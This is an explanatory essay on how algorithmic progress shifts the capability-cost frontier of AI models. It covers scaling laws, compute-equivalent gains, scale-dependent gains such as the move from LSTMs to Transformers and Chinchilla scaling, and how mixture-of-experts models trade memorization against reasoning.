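# How algorithmic progress moves the capability–cost frontier of AI systems

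## What does it mean for a better algorithm to move the capability–cost frontier?

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence means getting more out of the same amount of computation. "Algorithm" here covers a model's architecture, its training methods and data, and the techniques developers add after training, which is nearly everything except the quantity of computing power. The capability–cost frontier is the line through the best results that known methods can achieve at each budget. A better algorithm moves this line by raising the best result at a given budget.

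### Compute, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the model predicts text well, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that this takes. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. The developer pays for training once. Inference cost is the number of operations, the number of tokens or the money needed each time the trained model runs a task. The usual approximation for a standard model is two operations per parameter for each generated token, which *Policy-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Effective Reasoning* (2026) also uses.

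Researchers measure capability mainly by loss and by benchmark scores. Loss is the model's average error in predicting text it did not see in training, so lower is better. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, with a scoring rule.

Loss falls with compute in a fairly regular manner. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that it follows a power law in model size, in data and in training compute, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. A scaling law is a fitted formula of this sort. In its basic form it reads

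L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

where C is compute, L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute removes (text is never fully predictable), and α sets how fast the rest of the error shrinks. The exponent is small. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained a series of small modern models and obtained α = 0.093. With that value, ten times the compute removes only about 19% of the error above the floor, and halving that error takes roughly 1,700 times the compute. This is why a better method is worth so much: the alternative is to buy the same improvement at a ruinous rate. The formula remains a fit to a limited range, though. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a local empirical model whose slope can differ from one regime to another.

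### Dominance and the frontier

One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure considered, including cost, and better on at least one. The frontier is the set of systems that no other available system dominates. Five invented systems, each with one price and one score, illustrate this.

| System | Price per 1,000 tasks | Score | Does another system dominate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
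| A | $1 | 50 | No |
| B | $2 | 62 | No |
| C | $3 | 58 | Yes: B costs less and scores higher |
| D | $6 | 75 | No |
| E | $9 | 75 | Yes: D has the same score for less |

A, B and D form the frontier. System A has the lowest score but is on the frontier because it is the cheapest. E ties for the top score but is not on the frontier, because a buyer can get the same 75 points for $6. Neither A nor D dominates the other, so the choice between them depends on how much the extra 25 points are worth to the buyer. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) proves that any finite list of systems has exactly one such frontier: if every system were dominated by another, the chain of dominance would never end, which is impossible in a finite list.

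On real frontiers, most of the gain in capability typically comes at the low-price end. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) plots accuracy against price for one narrow task, deciding which meaning of a word a sentence uses. The high-accuracy part of the frontier begins at $8.80 per million items, where a small Qwen model gets 85.6% right, and ends at $10,700, where GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting gets 95.6%. Switching from a system within about three percentage points of the top to GPT-5.5 at medium effort closes most of the remaining gap, but multiplies the price per item by about 172.

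Running a single method at many budgets traces a curve, and the frontier is the outer edge of all these curves together. A new method therefore moves the frontier only where its curve lies beyond the existing edge. Suppose we add a system F to the table, at $2 and 70 points. F dominates B and C, so the frontier moves in the middle. The ends of the frontier stay where they were, because A is still cheaper than F and D still scores higher.

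### Three events that look alike on a chart

At least three different events can look like algorithmic progress on a chart of best scores or falling prices over time.

The simplest way to raise a model's score without moving the frontier is to use more compute along an unchanged curve. Many current models can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, a form of test-time compute that the user can switch on or off. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compares the two settings for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. With reasoning off, the model answered 53.0% of the questions correctly, using an average of 1,943 tokens. With reasoning on, it reached 77.1% using 8,728 tokens, a gain of 24 points for 4.5 times the tokens, with no change to its parameters. Developing the ability to reason at length may well have been an algorithmic advance, but switching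 it on only moves the model along its existing curve.

A good part of the improvement in headline benchmark scores comes from spending more. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined benchmark results with historical prices for April 2024 to November 2025. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, scores at a fixed cost improved about half as fast as scores overall. The rest of the improvement went together with higher spending per test.

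Hardware can also get cheaper. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. The estimate uses the chips' peak specifications, so actual workloads may gain more or less. Cheaper chips lower the dollar cost of both old and new models, but they do not reduce the number of operations a given model needs, so the frontier would not move on a chart with operations on the cost axis.

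A better algorithm gets more capability from the same number of operations, or the same capability from fewer. Researchers can observe this directly when they can count operations and hold them equal. For commercial models, they mostly have to work from prices, which also include the seller's margin. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 per year. To reduce the effect of shrinking margins, the study looked at open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, leaving sellers little room for a markup. It then divided out the fall in hardware prices and attributed the remaining factor of about 3 per year to algorithms. An error in either correction would therefore affect that estimate.

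### The compute-equivalent gain

Researchers need a common unit to measure how far a method moves the curve, because ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a knowledge test are not the same amount of progress. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) convert both into training compute. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which the old method's training compute must be multiplied to match the new method's result. To calculate it, researchers measure the new method's score at compute C, estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need for the same score, and divide C′ by C.

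In an invented example, an old method scores 60 with 8 × 10²² FLOP of training compute and gains 3 points with every doubling. A new method scores 60 with 2 × 10²² FLOP, a quarter of the compute, so the gain is a factor of 4. If the new method also gains 3 points per doubling, it scores 66 with the full 8 × 10²² FLOP. The old method would need four times as much compute, 32 × 10²² FLOP, to reach that score. The compute saved at an equal score and the points gained at equal compute are the same shift of the curve, measured horizontally and vertically. Some researchers call the product of the gain and the actual compute "effective compute", which here is 4 × 8 × 10²² = 32 × 10²² FLOP.

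A post in Epoch AI's newsletter gives a real example of the vertical reading. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b took about the same training compute as the company's 2020 model, GPT-3, but scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The post estimates a gain of 2 to 5 times per year, based on how earlier GPT models' scores rose with compute. This range comes from one benchmark and a handful of models, so it is not very reliable.

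The two readings agree in the invented case because the two curves run parallel. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues drop that assumption and define the gain as a function f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. A single number describes the gain at every budget only if f is constant. Otherwise the gain is scale-dependent, and any single number holds for only one budget. The gain is undefined if the old method levels off below the new method's score, because no amount of compute would then let the old method match it.

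Many published gains are lower bounds. Davidson and colleagues searched the literature for cases in which a small model with some enhancement beats a larger one without it. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, outscored GPT-3 on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those benchmarks was more than 20-fold. Toolformer was not necessarily as good in general as a model with 20 times its training compute, because extra compute tends to help with most tasks, while a calculator helps with arithmetic.

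### Which cost?

The compute-equivalent gain counts only training compute, but a method that saves training compute can make each use of the model more expensive. In one technique from the survey by Davidson and colleagues, a separate verifier rates 100 candidate solutions to a problem and submits the best. This improved performance on a mathematics benchmark as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold would, but it made inference about 200 times as expensive. The technique is a large advance when score is plotted against training compute, but may be no advance when score is plotted against cost per answer.

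*The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) described the general problem and gave it its name. Researchers tended to report one indicator of cost, typically the number of parameters or operations, and to assume that the others would move with it, but often they do not. The paper's clearest example is the Vision Transformer, an image model that cuts a picture into square patches and processes them as a sequence. Enlarging the patches from 8 to 64 pixels a side raises the number of parameters from 86.5 to 95.3 million, but it also shortens the sequence, so the operations per image fall by a factor of 84 and the time by a factor of 65.

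Architecture changes produce the same kind of reversal. A Universal Transformer reuses one set of parameters at every layer, so it looks efficient by parameter count and inefficient by operations. A mixture of experts uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it has the opposite profile. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) finds that mixture-of-experts models consistently lead when the cost axis shows inference operations. An operator short of memory might draw the frontier differently, because the machine has to hold every expert in memory, including idle ones.

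Operation counts don't reliably predict speed either. A deep, narrow network has to run its layers one after another, while a shallow, wide one can do more of its work in parallel. Dehghani and colleagues compared a deep and a shallow Vision Transformer with similar parameter and operation counts. The deep one was clearly better when judged by those two measures, but its advantage became doubtful when they measured milliseconds per image. Latency, the time a user waits for one answer, can also diverge from throughput, the number of answers a machine produces per second, because a machine can process many requests in one batch.

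For a buyer, the best measure of cost seems to be the total dollars spent on a task. The price per million tokens that sellers quote can be misleading, because models differ widely in how many tokens they use. *RealityBench* (2026), a test of how well models document physical work from images, lists a price of $1.20 per million output tokens for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $2.50 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Yet the whole test cost $8.67 with the DeepSeek model and $0.73 with the Gemini model, because the DeepSeek model generated an average of 4,903 reasoning tokens per item and the Gemini model generated none. According to *The Price of Thinking* (2026), an earlier study of reasoning models found that list prices gave the wrong order of actual costs in about one in three of 336 comparisons.

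A claim that one system dominates another is incomplete unless it specifies which cost is being compared. The cost of the finished task is the sensible measure for a buyer. Counting operations is better for judging whether one algorithm improves on another, although the count misses some things, because monetary cost also depends on chip prices and profit margins. With either measure, training and inference should be counted separately.

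### One capability or many

The vertical axis has a similar difficulty. "Capability" can be a single number, such as loss or a benchmark average, or a capability profile, which keeps the scores for separate abilities apart. The choice affects the result. Davidson and colleagues estimated that InstructGPT, OpenAI's method of training a model on human examples and preferences, produced a gain of more than 3,900 for following instructions and more than 130 on some other language benchmarks, but they found no gain on many others. A user could not predict performance on a particular task from an average of these figures. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) describes the 2026 frontier as fragmented in this way, with different models leading on different tasks, so that a buyer does best by sending each task to the model that suits it.

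If capability is measured by a single score, a newer system dominates an older one when it scores higher and costs no more. If capability is instead a profile of separately scored abilities, the newer system must also do at least as well on every ability, and each ability added to the profile is another on which it could do worse.

Does a better algorithm move the whole frontier, at small budgets as well as large ones, or only part of it? And does the newer system match or beat an older one of equal cost on every ability, or does it improve some abilities at the expense of others?

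## Do algorithmic gains apply at every compute budget?

A method that saves three quarters of the compute on a small model may save a much larger share on a large one, or nothing. The saving depends on how fast error falls as compute grows, both for the new method and for the one it replaces. By fitting a scaling law to each method, researchers can calculate the saving at any compute budget. Most estimates of algorithmic progress, however, give a single factor per year without specifying a budget.

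### Parallel, steeper and crossing curves

Reducible loss is the part of the loss above the floor L∞. Suppose it equals a·C^(−α) for the old method and b·C^(−β) for the new one. To find the compute-equivalent gain f, we set the new method's loss at C/f equal to the old method's loss at C:

b · (C/f)^(−β) = a · C^(−α)

Solving for f gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is constant. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the new curve is then a parallel copy of the old one, shifted to the left. If β is larger than α, the new curve is steeper and the gain grows with the budget. Two curves with different exponents always meet somewhere, at

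C = (b/a)^(1/(β − α))

and below that budget the old method is the better one. In practice, it matters where this point lies. If it lies below any budget that a developer would use, the new method wins everywhere, by a growing margin. If it lies among the budgets in use, developers with little compute should keep the old method while the others switch.

With α = 0.08 and β = 0.10, the power of C is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so each hundredfold rise in compute multiplies the gain by 100^0.2, or about 2.5. The table compares a parallel shift with two steeper curves that have these exponents and differ only in where they cross the old curve. All the numbers are invented.

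| Old method's budget (FLOP) | Gain, parallel curves | Gain, curves crossing at 10¹⁶ | Gain, curves crossing at 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 4 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 10²⁰ | 4 | 6.3 | 1 |
| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 2.5 |
| 10²⁴ | 4 | 40 | 6.3 |

A gain of 0.4 means that the new method needs 2.5 times as much compute as the old one. The reverse can also happen, where a new method helps only at small budgets. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research group Forethought in August 2026, cites a study in which filtering the training data improves small runs but loses its benefit as compute grows.

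These large differences in compute correspond to small differences in loss. At equal budgets, the ratio of the new method's reducible loss to the old one's falls by only about 9% for each hundredfold rise in compute. Small errors in the fitted curves therefore cause large errors in the estimated gain. The crossing point is even more sensitive to such errors. With these exponents, a 5% error in b/a moves it by a factor of more than 11.

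The result also depends on whether C is the old method's compute or the new method's. The formula above uses the old method's. If C is the new method's compute, the gain is (a/b)^(1/α) · C^(β/α − 1), and a hundredfold increase in C multiplies it by 3.2 rather than 2.5. Both versions are correct, but a published gain is ambiguous unless it specifies which one it uses.

Researchers who measure the gain at a fixed level of performance make a similar choice, because an easy target corresponds to a small budget. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) re-examined an earlier estimate for image classifiers and found that the pace of progress could vary by about a factor of ten between easy and difficult targets. Even an early model can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so later algorithms look less valuable when the target is easy.

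### The eight-month halving time

The best-known estimate for language models assumes parallel curves. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, gathered more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of text. They started from a scaling law with one term for the number of parameters, N, and one for the number of training tokens, D. They then replaced both with "effective" quantities that grow with the calendar year Y:

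N_eff = N · e^(g·(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · e^(h·(Y − Y₀))

In this fitted model, a system from a later year behaves as if it had more parameters and data than it really has. Training compute is proportional to N·D, so effective compute grows at the rate g + h. At the estimated rate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

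In the statistical model that Ho and colleagues chose, the algorithmic gain depends only on the date. Two developers who train AI models in the same year therefore benefit equally from that year's methods, even if one has a thousand times the other's budget. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents change over time, and these predicted held-out results almost as well, so it is hard to tell from the data whether progress produces a parallel shift or a change of slope.

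Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive. They found no gain as large as 10,000-fold anywhere in their data, and they warn that recent innovations may bring little or no benefit at much smaller scales. They write that their work offers no compelling evidence that the full set of modern methods would let a very small model match a much larger one.

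Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. This can bias the estimates, because the fitted model treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. If developers with better methods use less data because they can lead the field without more, models with large datasets will tend to have worse methods. The fit will then underestimate the value of data and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time. If the developers with the most data also have the best methods, the error is in the opposite direction.

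Whitfill simulated negative and positive correlations between dataset size and unobserved quality, using the dataset sizes and dates that Ho and colleagues had collected. With the true rate of progress set at 45% a year, a correlation of −0.5 raised the estimate to 93%, and a correlation of +0.5 lowered it to 16.5%. The size of these errors depends on how much developers differ in quality, which Whitfill had to assume.

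Controlled experiments suggest that the estimate by Ho and colleagues is biased upward. They give an exponent on data of about 0.37, whereas the fit by Ho and colleagues gives 0.04. The rate of progress is the time coefficient divided by this exponent, so on a first pass the estimate would be about nine times too high. Whitfill adds that the two exponents could differ for many reasons other than bias, and they probably do, because the full correction would be implausibly large. Dividing the yearly growth rate by nine would reduce the gain over the whole period from 22,000-fold to about 3-fold, and controlled tests find larger gains than that even on tiny models.

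### Replacing one component at a time

Experiments avoid this selection problem because the researcher decides which algorithm gets which budget. Gundlach and colleagues used experiments to try to account for the 22,000-fold gain. They mainly compared two architectures, the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the Transformer. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. A Transformer, introduced in 2017 and now used in most language models, compares each token directly with the tokens before it.

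The first experiments were ablations, which replaced one component of a small modern Transformer with an alternative, usually an older one. The model had 3.6 million parameters, and the experiments measured the compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest value that all variants attained. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from rescaling values before each layer instead of after it. The modern optimizer AdamW reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.67 compared with plain stochastic gradient descent, a newer way of encoding word positions by 1.44, and a newer activation function by 1.17. The choice between common learning-rate schedules changed the compute needed by less than 5%.

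The combined effect of these gains is smaller than their product. Based on the separate tests, reverting four components at once, to approximate the Transformer of 2017, should have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but the estimated factor was only 1.33. For the whole path from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the product of the separate gains was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component performs worse in a modern system than in its original one, so separate tests exaggerate the value of replacing it. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because they read the factor of 1.33 off fitted curves, and individual training runs give 2.7 for the same comparison.

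They then included generous estimates from the literature for changes they had not tested: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The tested and untested changes together gave a factor of about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained when compared with 22,000.

### Transformers against LSTMs at growing scale

Gundlach and colleagues therefore tested next whether the gains grow with compute. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, tuned the learning rate separately for each, and fitted a power law to the best results at 10¹⁶ FLOP and above.

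| Model family | Exponent | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, one layer | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| Transformer with 2017-style components | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |

The LSTM's curve is clearly flatter than the modern Transformer's. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach 2.5. Using the fitted values in the crossing formula, the two curves cross near 10¹³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the smallest budget in the fit. The crossing therefore has no practical importance, at least for this kind of text and this LSTM.

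Extrapolated to 2017 compute budgets, the Transformer's gain is about 77-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with a 60-fold gain that they attribute to Ho and colleagues, but that figure seems to be a translation result that Ho and colleagues quote from earlier work. Ho and colleagues' own fit gives a 7.2-fold gain, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7, and assumes that the architecture lowers reducible loss by the same proportion at every scale.

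The two Transformer curves are almost parallel, and so are the curves for the two optimizers. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the many refinements since 2017 help about equally at all budgets. Taken literally, though, the small difference between 0.089 and 0.093 would mean that the combined gain from these refinements rises from about 1.1 at 10¹⁶ FLOP to about 2 at 10²² FLOP.

### The Kaplan-to-Chinchilla correction

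A developer also has to divide a given budget between a larger model and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any increase on the model. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found that the two should grow in roughly equal proportion, a rule now called Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. Later studies traced the error in the earlier recommendation to testing small models, leaving some parameters out of the count, and using a warm-up phase of constant length.

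Gundlach and colleagues assumed the Chinchilla formula is correct and calculated how much compute a developer wastes by following the older advice. At 10²³ FLOP, that advice gives a model with about 220 billion parameters and 75 billion training tokens, while the formula's optimum is about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. The gain from switching to the optimum is negligible near 10¹⁹ FLOP, but rises to a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and about 7 at 10²³. It also rises at smaller budgets, reaching about 2.6 at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The performance curves for the two approaches touch without crossing because, under the formula, no other way of dividing the budget between parameters and tokens can beat the optimum.

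This gain came from dividing the budget better, without a new architecture or component, and it was negligible at the scale where the two rules agreed. Ho and colleagues calculated a smaller range for the same correction, from a factor of 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2 to a factor of 4 for the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. They also note that GPT-3 and PaLM used fewer than two training tokens per parameter, which is close to what the older rule recommends. For many other models, it is unknown which rule the developers followed.

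### Reconstructing the historical gain

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical budget among notable models in 2023. Replacing the LSTM with a Transformer trained by the older rule gives a 352-fold gain. Chinchilla scaling multiplies that by 3.7, and the changes they treat as independent of scale, including mixture of experts, multiply it by another 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, 6.5 times smaller than 22,000.

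Because the factors multiply, the paper measures their shares on a logarithmic scale. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total, and the switch from LSTM to Transformer alone accounts for 72%. At a budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same methods give only about a 20-fold gain. The paper estimates that Moore's law would have improved hardware about 32-fold in ten years, so algorithms may have progressed more slowly than chips for small training runs.

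If this is right, much of the apparent algorithmic progress came from larger compute budgets. Training compute for notable models grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year, and each increase raised the advantage of existing methods. In a fit that includes only the date, this growing advantage would look like steady invention of new methods.

### Progress relative to what?

When a gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each larger than the last but otherwise unchanged. The gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while the gain over dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, stays at a factor of 2, a growth rate of 0%.

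Both rates describe the same models. The gain over the LSTM grows roughly with the cube root of compute, so a 4.1-fold increase in compute raises it about 1.6-fold. The gain will keep rising as long as compute budgets grow, even without new algorithms. But developers who already use Transformers don't benefit from a growing advantage over the LSTM, which the field has abandoned.

An annual rate of algorithmic progress is therefore incomplete without a reference method. For forecasting, the best current method is probably the most informative reference, because the rate measured against 2012 methods can be high even when there is no progress relative to current ones.

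### How far to trust the extrapolation

The 3,360 figure is extrapolated from small experiments. By the usual rule of thumb, the largest Transformer run took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation to 2023 covers nearly five orders of magnitude of compute. The paper's sensitivity analysis varies the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. If the curves keep their measured position at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranges from 485 to 35,860. If the fitted coefficients stay fixed instead, it ranges from 17 to 2.16 million, but this test is less sensible because it also changes the predicted losses inside the measured range. In all these cases, the two scale-dependent changes make up most of the gain.

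The fitted exponents have errors of at most 0.001, but that is little evidence that the lines stay straight at larger scales. The Kaplan scaling rule also fitted well on the small models it was derived from, but its recommendations were poor at larger scale. One cause was the treatment of embedding parameters, which form the table that turns tokens into vectors. This table holds more than 90% of the parameters in the largest LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues trained.

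The LSTM is the weakest part of the comparison. It always had one layer, while the Transformers gained layers as they grew wider. Gundlach and colleagues tested an LSTM with two layers and got worse results at every size, so using one layer is reasonable within the tested range. It is harder to defend at 10²² FLOP, where probably no one would build a one-layer network. Training also passed error signals back through only 32 tokens at a time, which may have handicapped the LSTM.

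The LSTMs and Transformers received comparable learning-rate tuning, and removing dropout, a standard safeguard against overfitting, helped the LSTM considerably. Still, researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap between the two or even change the slope. They cite stochastic gradient descent as an example. Researchers long considered it inferior to other optimizers for training Transformers, until a later study used different settings and got nearly equal performance.

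Some weaknesses of the comparison favour the Transformer, but the short sequences may understate its advantage. All the models worked with sequences of 128 tokens, and Ho and colleagues observe that the advantage may be larger on texts of more than a thousand tokens.

The estimated gain also depends on whether the budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is for the old method or the new one. With the rounded coefficients in the table above and data allocated optimally, switching from the LSTM to a 2017-style Transformer yields a gain of about 1,400-fold if this is the Transformer's budget, but only about 230-fold if it is the LSTM's. The published value for the two scale-dependent changes together, 1,309-fold, fits the Transformer's budget. However, the paper's formal definition starts from the old method's budget, which would make the total gain about 600-fold rather than 3,360-fold.

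The rough agreement with 22,000 adds little support, because that number is itself an extrapolation, and the researchers who made it distrust it. Forethought quotes a total of 21,400 from the same paper, but the current version gives 3,360, so the reconstruction has evidently changed a lot between versions. The measured rise from 7.9 to 29 is much better evidence than any of these totals, and it shows that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute within the tested range. The size of that advantage at the scale of modern models is still uncertain by at least a factor of ten.

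All of this evidence concerns loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places many benchmarks on a common scale, could not examine whether algorithmic gains depend on the compute budget, because it had too few starting models across different orders of magnitude of compute.

### A second set of small experiments

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, asked whether language models would keep improving if the supply of compute stopped growing. They classed innovations as compute-dependent if they help mainly at large scale, and compute-independent if they help at any scale. They classed the Transformer as compute-dependent and estimated from the original translation results that it gave a 20- to 50-fold gain.

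They then trained small GPT-2-style models of about 50 and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. Each method's gain is relative to a baseline without that method.

| Method | Class | Gain, 50 million | Gain, 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
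| Both independent methods plus FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Multi-query attention saves memory by letting parts of the attention mechanism share data, sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, and FlashAttention is a faster implementation of the standard attention calculation. Sanderson and colleagues interpret the table as confirming their two classes. The compute-dependent methods hurt the smaller model and barely hurt the larger one, as expected if the curves cross at a somewhat higher budget.

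The support is weaker than it looks, since neither of these methods reached a gain above 1. The sparse attention result is also hard to reconcile with the paper's definition of gain, because sparse attention achieved a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model, which should imply a gain of at least 1. The supposedly compute-independent gains also shrank, and the combined gain fell by almost half in a model little more than twice the size. With only two model sizes and a short training schedule, this may be noise or a real decline with scale. Gundlach and colleagues found no such decline when they compared old and modern Transformers.

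The two studies also disagree about how gains combine. Sanderson and colleagues measured a joint gain close to the product of the separate gains, while Gundlach and colleagues measured one much smaller than the product. So neither the small gains nor the way they combine is settled yet.

### Progress where developers are looking

In economics, *A New View of Technological Change* (Atkinson and Stiglitz, 1969) criticised the habit of treating technical progress as a shift of the entire production function, the curve that shows what firms can produce with different combinations of inputs. A firm that learns to run one technique better may learn nothing about the others. In that case, progress pushes the curve outwards near the technique in use and leaves the rest unchanged. In AI, training budgets correspond to these techniques, and a laboratory that trains models at 10²⁵ FLOP may learn things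 that are useless at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the extreme case in a simple model. The conventional assumption is that capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Doubling A then doubles capability at any budget. Their alternative is

capability = min(A, T) × T

With compute T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further to 20 adds nothing. If T then rises to 20, capability rises to 400. Better algorithms can therefore accumulate unused until someone has enough compute to benefit from them.

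Cunningham and colleagues write that Gundlach and colleagues have shown "conclusively" that the conventional model is wrong, which seems too strong for an extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. Their more interesting point is that algorithms may favour large budgets because developers expected their budgets to grow and looked for methods suited to larger ones. If compute stopped growing, developers could look for methods suited to small budgets instead, and past rates of progress would be a poor guide to what they might find.

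This is somewhat plausible, because Cunningham and colleagues report in the same paper that the training time needed to reach the loss of GPT-2, a small model by current standards, fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. They attribute this to algorithms, and it is far larger than the small-scale gains in the ablations. The comparison is loose, because training time also depends on faster code and the hardware used. Still, it suggests that people can make large gains on a fixed, modest target when they work on it.

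Scale dependence also affects which methods researchers discover. A method that starts to outperform the old one at 10²⁰ FLOP looks like a failure in an experiment at 10¹⁸. Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute would slow the discovery of algorithms as well as their use. Forethought also concludes that growing budgets make scale-dependent methods hard to overlook, since even a poor implementation of the Transformer would now easily beat an LSTM.

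The same question matters for proposals to cap the size of training runs. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year at all scales, a fixed cap soon becomes ineffective, though it would last longer if the gains depend on scale. Forethought reports that, with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the total gain in the version of the reconstruction it used falls from 21,400-fold to 155-fold. This lengthens the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency from about 7 months to about 13. Almost all of the remaining gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, so without another change of that size, progress at fixed compute would probably be much slower than a 13-month doubling time implies.

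## Do new architectures win on every ability at equal cost?

A new architecture may lower the average loss at a given budget and still do worse than the old one on some ability, because two models with the same average loss can be good at different things. New architectures are usually compared with the dense Transformer. Mixture-of-experts models differ from it by using only some of their parameters for each token, while state space and linear attention models differ by not comparing each token directly with all the earlier ones.

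### Active and total parameters

A Transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. A model's total parameters include every expert, while its active parameters are only those that process a given token. The active parameters largely determine the number of operations per token, and the total parameters determine how much memory the model needs.

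*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang et al., 2025) cites DeepSeekMoE, which has 16 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active. It performed about as well as a dense 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of data. DeepSeekMoE needed a little over a third of the operations per token but more than twice the memory, so neither model dominates if both compute and memory count.

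### Experts help memorization more than reasoning

Extra experts do not improve all abilities equally. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) trained dense and mixture-of-experts models on two artificial tasks. One was to memorize phone books with 100,000 to 3 million invented entries. The size of the largest book a model could recall with at least 90% accuracy rose with its total number of parameters, even when the router used only 2 of 64 experts. One mixture with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense model with ten times that number.

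In the other task, the models received a list of the connections in a network of 50 points and had to find the shortest path between two of them. Adding experts improved accuracy only slightly, and accuracy rose with the number of active parameters instead.

The paper's theory suggests that width is the reason. The width of a model is the length of the vector that represents each token, and the number of parameters in a layer grows with the square of the width. A mixture with K experts therefore has to be narrower by a factor of √K than a dense model with the same total number of parameters, so 64 experts make it eight times narrower. Jelassi and colleagues prove that, to decide whether two points in a network connect through a third, a one-layer model needs a width that grows almost in proportion to the number of points. No number of experts can make up for too little width.

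Memorization has no such bottleneck, because the router can divide the facts among the experts. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, storing yes-or-no labels for a million random inputs takes about a million parameters in either architecture. But a mixture-of-experts model with a width of 100 and 100 experts needs only about 20,000 of those parameters to be active for any one input.

Jelassi and colleagues trained language models with up to 2.1 billion parameters on about 65 billion tokens of either general text or mathematics. Mixtures roughly matched dense models with the same total parameters on five tests of world knowledge, but did worse on nine tests of commonsense and five of mathematics. The larger mixtures also lost more accuracy than dense models did when moving from mathematics problems in the training data to new ones, which suggests that they relied more on memorized problems.

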